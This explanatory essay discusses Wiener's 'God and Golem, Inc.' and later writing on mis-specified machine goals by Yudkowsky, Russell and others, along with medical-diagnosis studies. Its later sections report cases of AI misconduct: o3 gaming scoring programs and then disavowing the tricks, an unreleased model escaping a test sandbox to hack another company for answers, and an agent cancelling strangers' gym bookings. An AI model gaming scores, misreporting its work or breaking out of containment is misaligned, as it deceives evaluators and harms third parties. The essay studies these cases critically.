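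Translation is harder, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a translation good. It should give its readers the same impression that the original gives to people who know the original language. Wiener suggests a partial test, in which one machine translates English into Danish, another translates the Danish back, and an English reader checks that the meaning has survived. He admits that passing this test would not be enough. Two machines could pass perfectly without any Danish if the first replaced every English word with a number and the second turned the numbers back into words.

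Wiener therefore wants an expert human translator to act as critic and teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher does. The machine could offer several versions of each sentence and leave the choice to the critic. He recommends the same for medicine, where a machine could pick out signs of disease but a doctor should complete the diagnosis.

Wiener thought the goals also need revision. In his view a society, like a body, stays stable through constant correction, and people must reconsider the basis of this stability every generation or so. He blamed both sides in the Cold War for trying to make the ideas of a past age permanent. Adam Smith wrote early in the first industrial revolution, and Marx in the middle of it. When Wiener argued this in a Soviet philosophy journal in 1961, the journal also ran a longer article explaining his errors from a Marxist standpoint. He was sure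 American readers would have objected almost as strongly.

These remedies are hard to reconcile with the demand that designers foresee every step. A designer who could do that would not need a critic, and no one could do it for a machine that learns, since Wiener had argued that Samuel's program developed habits its maker had not foreseen. The condition in the 1960 article removes most of the contradiction. People who can't interrupt a machine have to get its purpose right before they start, but those who can interrupt it are able to correct it as they go, as when a translator spends a minute fixing a bad sentence.

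Wiener's best remedy, having the machine learn from an expert, still has two difficulties. It works only where there are experts, and Wiener ends the chapter by repeating that atomic warfare, the case that worried him most, has none. He doesn't discuss the second difficulty, which is that a machine that learns from a critic learns to produce whatever the critic approves. If a critic of translations prefers smooth sentences and misses some of the errors in them, the machine will learn to write smooth sentences with errors of that kind. The critic's approval has become the stated goal, and it can differ from the quality of the translation just as points in a war game can differ from national survival.

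### Goals that keep changing

A critic's judgment can replace written rules only if it is consistent. Nobody can learn from the Queen's judgments in Alice's croquet game, because the rules keep changing. Wiener found economics uncomfortably similar, with important changes to the rules every ten years or so. A ton of steel means something different in the statistics after an invention changes how people make steel or what they use instead. He said the first aluminum skyscraper would affect the whole future demand for structural steel. He called applying precise formulas to such figures "a sham and a waste of time" and accused economists of copying the mathematics of the physics of 1850.

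A learner can cope with changing rules if it learns faster than they change. Ten years of quarterly statistics give 40 observations, about as many as the corrections Samuel's program made to its scoring in two games of checkers. Learning how a national economy works from so few observations would be hard. Wiener's argument is weaker where results come quickly, as they do for a shop that changes its prices every day.

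It also seems to conflict with his expectation, earlier in the book, that planners would turn war and business into formal games. But planners can always create such a game by choosing something to measure and calling it success. A machine can then learn to play the game very well while giving no weight to anything they didn't measure.

### The forecasts about translation and diagnosis

Wiener was too pessimistic when he called a machine working under an expert linguist "the best that we can hope of mechanical translation". By 2026 people routinely read complete machine translations that no linguist has checked. He was right that linguists would not supply a sufficient set of formal rules and that the machines would have to learn from people. But they learned mainly from huge collections of existing text, with much less correction by human teachers than he imagined. He also warned that even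 a small chance of error could be serious when an important decision depends on the translation, and courts and diplomats still use human translators.

Wiener thought that a machine diagnosing patients without a doctor, following a "closed, permanent policy", would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths". On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a Microsoft study of a system called MAI-DxO, which questions a patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system was right in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22% without it. On more typical emergency cases the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

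The patients in these cases were simulated. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain the method in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A language model with the full case file answers the system's questions and gives it only the test results it requests. If the system orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, this model makes up a plausible result. Another model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale that physicians wrote.

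One case shows why the questions matter. A man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. An ordinary language model attributed his illness to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked whether he had swallowed hand sanitizer, confirmed it with a test for toxic alcohols, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

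The study is good evidence that a machine can decide what to ask and can name the disease more often than a general physician working alone. Wiener's forecast, however, was about illness and death, which the study could not measure because it simulated the cases and treated no patients. The comparison also left out specialists, who would normally see the hardest cases. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the journal's patients was healthy, so those cases cannot be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. A real patient may also give a confused account or get worse while waiting for a test.

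The results do weaken Wiener's assumption that it is safer for a doctor to complete the diagnosis. Even with reference works, the physicians missed almost two-thirds of the difficult cases, so relying on a doctor may also lead to deaths. The word "permanent" in his forecast has held up better, since a system whose medical knowledge stopped in 2018 could not have diagnosed Covid-19.

Studies using real patients' cases have been more modest. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model given the histories of emergency patients was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation, much as Wiener would have wanted. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the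 physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but in up to six they corrected the chatbot or supplied something it had missed. The study had no comparison group.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at a Boston hospital. According to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), patients will receive their usual care, those who agree will also consult the system, and researchers will compare its advice with the doctors'. Because the doctors will still make the decisions, the trial will not show what happens to patients when a machine decides alone.

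## Reviews, the prize and later use in writing on AI risk

Wiener's first reviewers could not check his forecasts, so they judged the book on its argument and writing. Michael Crichton, a Harvard student who later wrote *Jurassic Park*, reviewed it for the student newspaper in the spring of 1964, soon after Wiener's death. In *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*, he called the book "both fascinating and frustrating". He thought that Wiener treated religion only secondarily, jumped between ideas like a mountain goat, and made many points that required advanced mathematics to follow. The last criticism is fair to the chapters on white boxes, but the argument about wishes needs no mathematics.

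Neville Moray reviewed the British edition in *New Blackfriars*, a Dominican journal, and recommended it highly. He found Wiener's God only distantly connected with the God of Christian theologians, but he mostly blamed the theologians, who he thought did not use language that other disciplines could understand.

In 1965 the book won the National Book Award in Science, Philosophy and Religion. Jerome Wiesner, a future president of MIT, gave the eulogy at the ceremony. According to WNYC's *Roethke and Bellow Headline 1965 National Book Awards* (2017), he struggled to summarize the book and ended with the comforting conclusion that man has nothing to fear from the machine, because God has nothing to fear from man. Wiener had argued nearly the opposite, that a creator can lose to its own creation.

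On 17 June 1965 Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, spoke at the dedication of a computer at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. He had proposed its name, Golem Aleph. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, he compared the 22 Hebrew letters that gave the old Golem life with the computer's zero and one. Scholem doubted that the Golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, whereas the new one seemed able to learn. He ended by telling the machine and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". The account doesn't mention Wiener, and the legend alone would have been enough to suggest the name.

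Samuel (1981) was still disagreeing with Wiener in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which comments on a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener had been much calmer about computers. Samuel says Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". Samuel cites the 1960 article as an example and doesn't mention the book. But he also says Wiener had been calm partly because he expected computers to remain far simpler than brains, and that Wiener had failed to foresee chips with a million circuit elements. If Wiener had felt safe because machines were weak, their growing power was a reason to worry more.

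### The same tales without Wiener

Three years later Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used two of Wiener's three tales, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. He cited them, along with Faust, to warn that the more freedom people give a servant in choosing the means, the more they expose themselves to accidents. Minsky doesn't mention Wiener in this passage. He also taught at MIT and may well have known the book, but the tales were famous before either man used them.

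Minsky added that people flatter themselves when they think they know what they want and only have trouble saying it. In his view their goals are ambiguous too, so a servant could listen perfectly and still have no clear wish to carry out. He also worried that a slight mistake in the design of a self-improving program could lead it to put its own goals ahead of people's.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, replaced the genie with an imaginary device called an Outcome Pump, which has no mind and resets time until the outcome its owner specified occurs. In his example, the owner's mother is in a burning building, so the owner asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that the list of exceptions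 would never end, and that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality. His essay doesn't mention Wiener, who had been more hopeful, at least about the war game, where he suggested writing the country's survival into the definition of victory.

One reader objected that the explosion happens only because the device favors distance so strongly. Ordinary rescues are far more common than explosions that throw people out of buildings. If the chance of a rescue without the device is 1 in 10 and that of such an explosion is 1 in 100,000, the device would have to favor the explosion by more than 10,000 to 1 to make it more likely than a rescue. So a machine that mostly does what people usually do, with a mild preference for better results, is much safer than one that searches for the highest possible score.

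In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who worked with Yudkowsky's research institute, used the name "Golem Genie" for a machine that follows instructions exactly. They explain the name by citing a scholarly history of golems and a Terry Pratchett novel, rather than Wiener's book. They cite the novel for a golem that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

A later post on the forum that carries Yudkowsky's essay compared the essay with passages from Wiener's 1960 article and noted how strongly they overlapped. The post quotes the article, not the book. The overlap shows that the two men had similar ideas, but not that Yudkowsky got his from Wiener.

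### Russell's version

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and coauthor of a leading AI textbook, stated the problem mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system that chooses the values of n variables, but whose goal depends on only k of them, will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, but doesn't name Wiener.

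The other variables go to extremes because they usually compete with the goal for a resource such as time. Suppose a factory's maintenance crew divides 100 hours a week between the production line and safety checks, and output is 10 times the square root of the hours spent on the line.

| Hours on the line | Hours on safety checks | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 70.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 94.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

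Here n is 2 and k is 1. A machine that maximizes output will choose the last row. Taking the final 10 hours from safety checks raises output by only about 5%, but the machine will still take them because safety isn't part of its goal. If the managers require at least 10 hours of checks, the machine will allot exactly 10. Russell is right to say "often" rather than "always", because a variable that doesn't compete with the goal, such as the color of the factory's walls, can stay as it is.

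In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. If the car takes this literally, it will reach 180 miles an hour. If the passenger adds that it must obey the speed limit, it will accelerate and brake as hard as it can and swerve through traffic. Russell notes that the self-driving cars then in development wouldn't accept such a request. He worries more about far more capable systems, whose mistakes could affect the whole world before anyone could correct the instructions.

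In this book Russell names Wiener and draws on both the article and *God and Golem, Inc.* He says that by 1960 Wiener had identified the central issue, the impossibility of defining human purposes correctly and completely. That is stronger than what Wiener wrote in the article. Wiener advised people to be quite sure of the purpose before they start a machine they cannot interrupt, which would be useless advice if nobody could ever follow it. Russell quotes the 1964 book for a different argument, that human weakness used to limit the harm.

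In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) wants engineers to stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that are uncertain what people want and learn about it from what people say and do. He argues that such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. But if the owner knows whether the plan is good and can stop a bad one, waiting for the owner's decision has an expected value of 6. A machine that is already certain whether the plan is good gains nothing by waiting.

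These figures hold only if the owner judges correctly. Russell acknowledges that people often don't act on their real preferences. A machine that watched someone lose at chess, and took every move as deliberate, might infer that the player wanted to lose. Wiener's use of a human critic raises the same problem.

### Christian, Arbesman and other readers of Wiener

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) also uses the sorcerer's apprentice. In a passage from the introduction, reproduced in the study guide SuperSummary, Christian says people will increasingly find themselves in the apprentice's position, scrambling to stop a force that obeys incomplete instructions. *'The Alignment Problem' Review* (2020) links the book's theme to Wiener's 1960 sentence about the purpose put into the machine.

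The review describes a program that learned to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk and suitable for treatment at home. Fewer of these patients died because hospitals considered them high-risk and usually gave them more intensive care immediately. The program had correctly learned what happened to them under that care, but doctors needed to know what would happen without it, and following the program's advice could have killed patients. As in Wiener's tales, the error came from the choice of what to predict, but it didn't require a powerful machine or an extreme plan.

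Samuel Arbesman notes that Christian also traces these concerns to *God and Golem, Inc.* Arbesman's essay, written as generative AI was spreading, is mainly about that book. It retells *The Monkey's Paw* and quotes Wiener's warning about machines set to win a war game. Urbanomic's *Cultivating Intelligence*, a chapter on AI ethics, also uses Wiener's remark about what magic grants and his tales of the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. In its version of the apprentice's story, the broom cleans rooms but no room is ever clean enough, whereas Goethe's broom only fetches water. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) lists *God and Golem, Inc.*, *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings* as works in which Wiener identified a new problem of control.

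Writers on AI risk still do not always mention Wiener when they retell these stories. Raghavan and Schneier's *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026) retells Midas, the apprentice and the golem without naming him. It also discusses Mary Shelley, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Crichton, who reviewed Wiener's book in 1964.

### Has language understanding made the genie obsolete?

Raghavan and Schneier, a computer scientist and a security expert, say that AI still cannot grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. Current language models give reason to doubt this. If asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they will suggest calling the fire department, without needing to be told that explosions are unacceptable.

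A further objection is that Wiener imagined people giving a goal to a machine that knew nothing else about what they wanted. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing and is then trained to follow instructions, so it can fill in much of what a request leaves out, as an employee does. Defenders of language models point out that they also usually do what people mean. If engineers can train a machine to aim at what people mean, they don't need to define it completely, and Yudkowsky's endless list of exceptions becomes unnecessary.

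The usual reply is that understanding a wish differs from wanting to fulfill it, since a swindler may understand a customer's wishes very well. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay complaining that people were misreading it as a claim that a superintelligent machine could not understand or predict human values. He said he had meant that human values are complicated and that all of that complexity has to get into the machine's goals. His critics answered that they had not confused understanding with wanting, since current models also act on what they understand. The note doesn't settle that disagreement, which is about how the models behave.

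Training can make a model fail to carry out a request it understands. About once a week for roughly a year, one user asked ChatGPT to write a poem that did not rhyme. It kept producing rhymes, although in a separate conversation it could explain what a rhyme was. An older, less capable model without the same training on human ratings could write unrhymed poems without trouble. ChatGPT evidently understood the request, but its training had given it a stronger habit of rhyming.

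In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported a larger body of evidence. Its researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model difficult programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which it raised its score by cheating. They found cheating in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of tasks and in 8 of 1,087 (less than 1%) on another. METR thought the rates differed probably because the model could see the whole scoring program in the first set. On one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, it searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring program had already worked out, and submitted that answer. When METR asked about such tricks, the models disavowed them.

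These results partly support both sides. The low rate on most tasks fits the view that models usually do what people mean, but the high rate on the others shows that a model can interpret people's meaning correctly and still pursue the score, especially when the way to get it is visible.

### Winning outside the rules

Cheating of this kind departs from Wiener's account. His machine wins a badly defined war game by the planners' rules, without changing the score or stealing the other side's plans. For o3, the scoring program was another thing on the computer it could use. One could defend Wiener by treating whatever the computer permits as the real rules, but designers would then have to foresee every weakness in the computer as well as everything they care about in the result.

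Raghavan and Schneier describe a more serious case from July 2026. OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated system. The model got out onto the internet and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to measure hacking ability, so the case is weak evidence of how often a product with safeguards would do this, but it shows that a capable model may treat the limits of a test as obstacles to get around. In a case reported that August, an AI agent got someone into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations.

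In an earlier essay, *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) propose measuring such behavior by how far an agent's actions depart from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They name misreadings after Dionysus, who granted Midas his wish. One example is an agent that buys a coffee plantation when someone wants a cup of coffee. They use the golem for agents that do what the user wanted but cause harm in the process, such as one that books a flight by breaking into the airline's database. Better understanding of language should reduce misreadings, but it will not by itself stop an agent that understands the request and harms the airline to fulfill it.

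The test Raghavan and Schneier propose would put agents in a closed copy of a real system, with tools they could misuse and some tasks that no one could complete honestly. It would weight each failure by the harm it would cause. It would also have to check that the agent did the job. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing every task or asking endless questions, which would be an example of the problem the test is meant to measure. Raghavan and Schneier have not run the test, so they give no results.

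EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) disputes Raghavan and Schneier's claim that the field lacks such measures, saying that people have discussed users' intent, and tried to measure it, since ChatGPT first appeared. Raghavan and Schneier do mention existing tests for cheating by coding agents and for unpredictable behavior in customer service, but they complain that nothing yet connects these tests.
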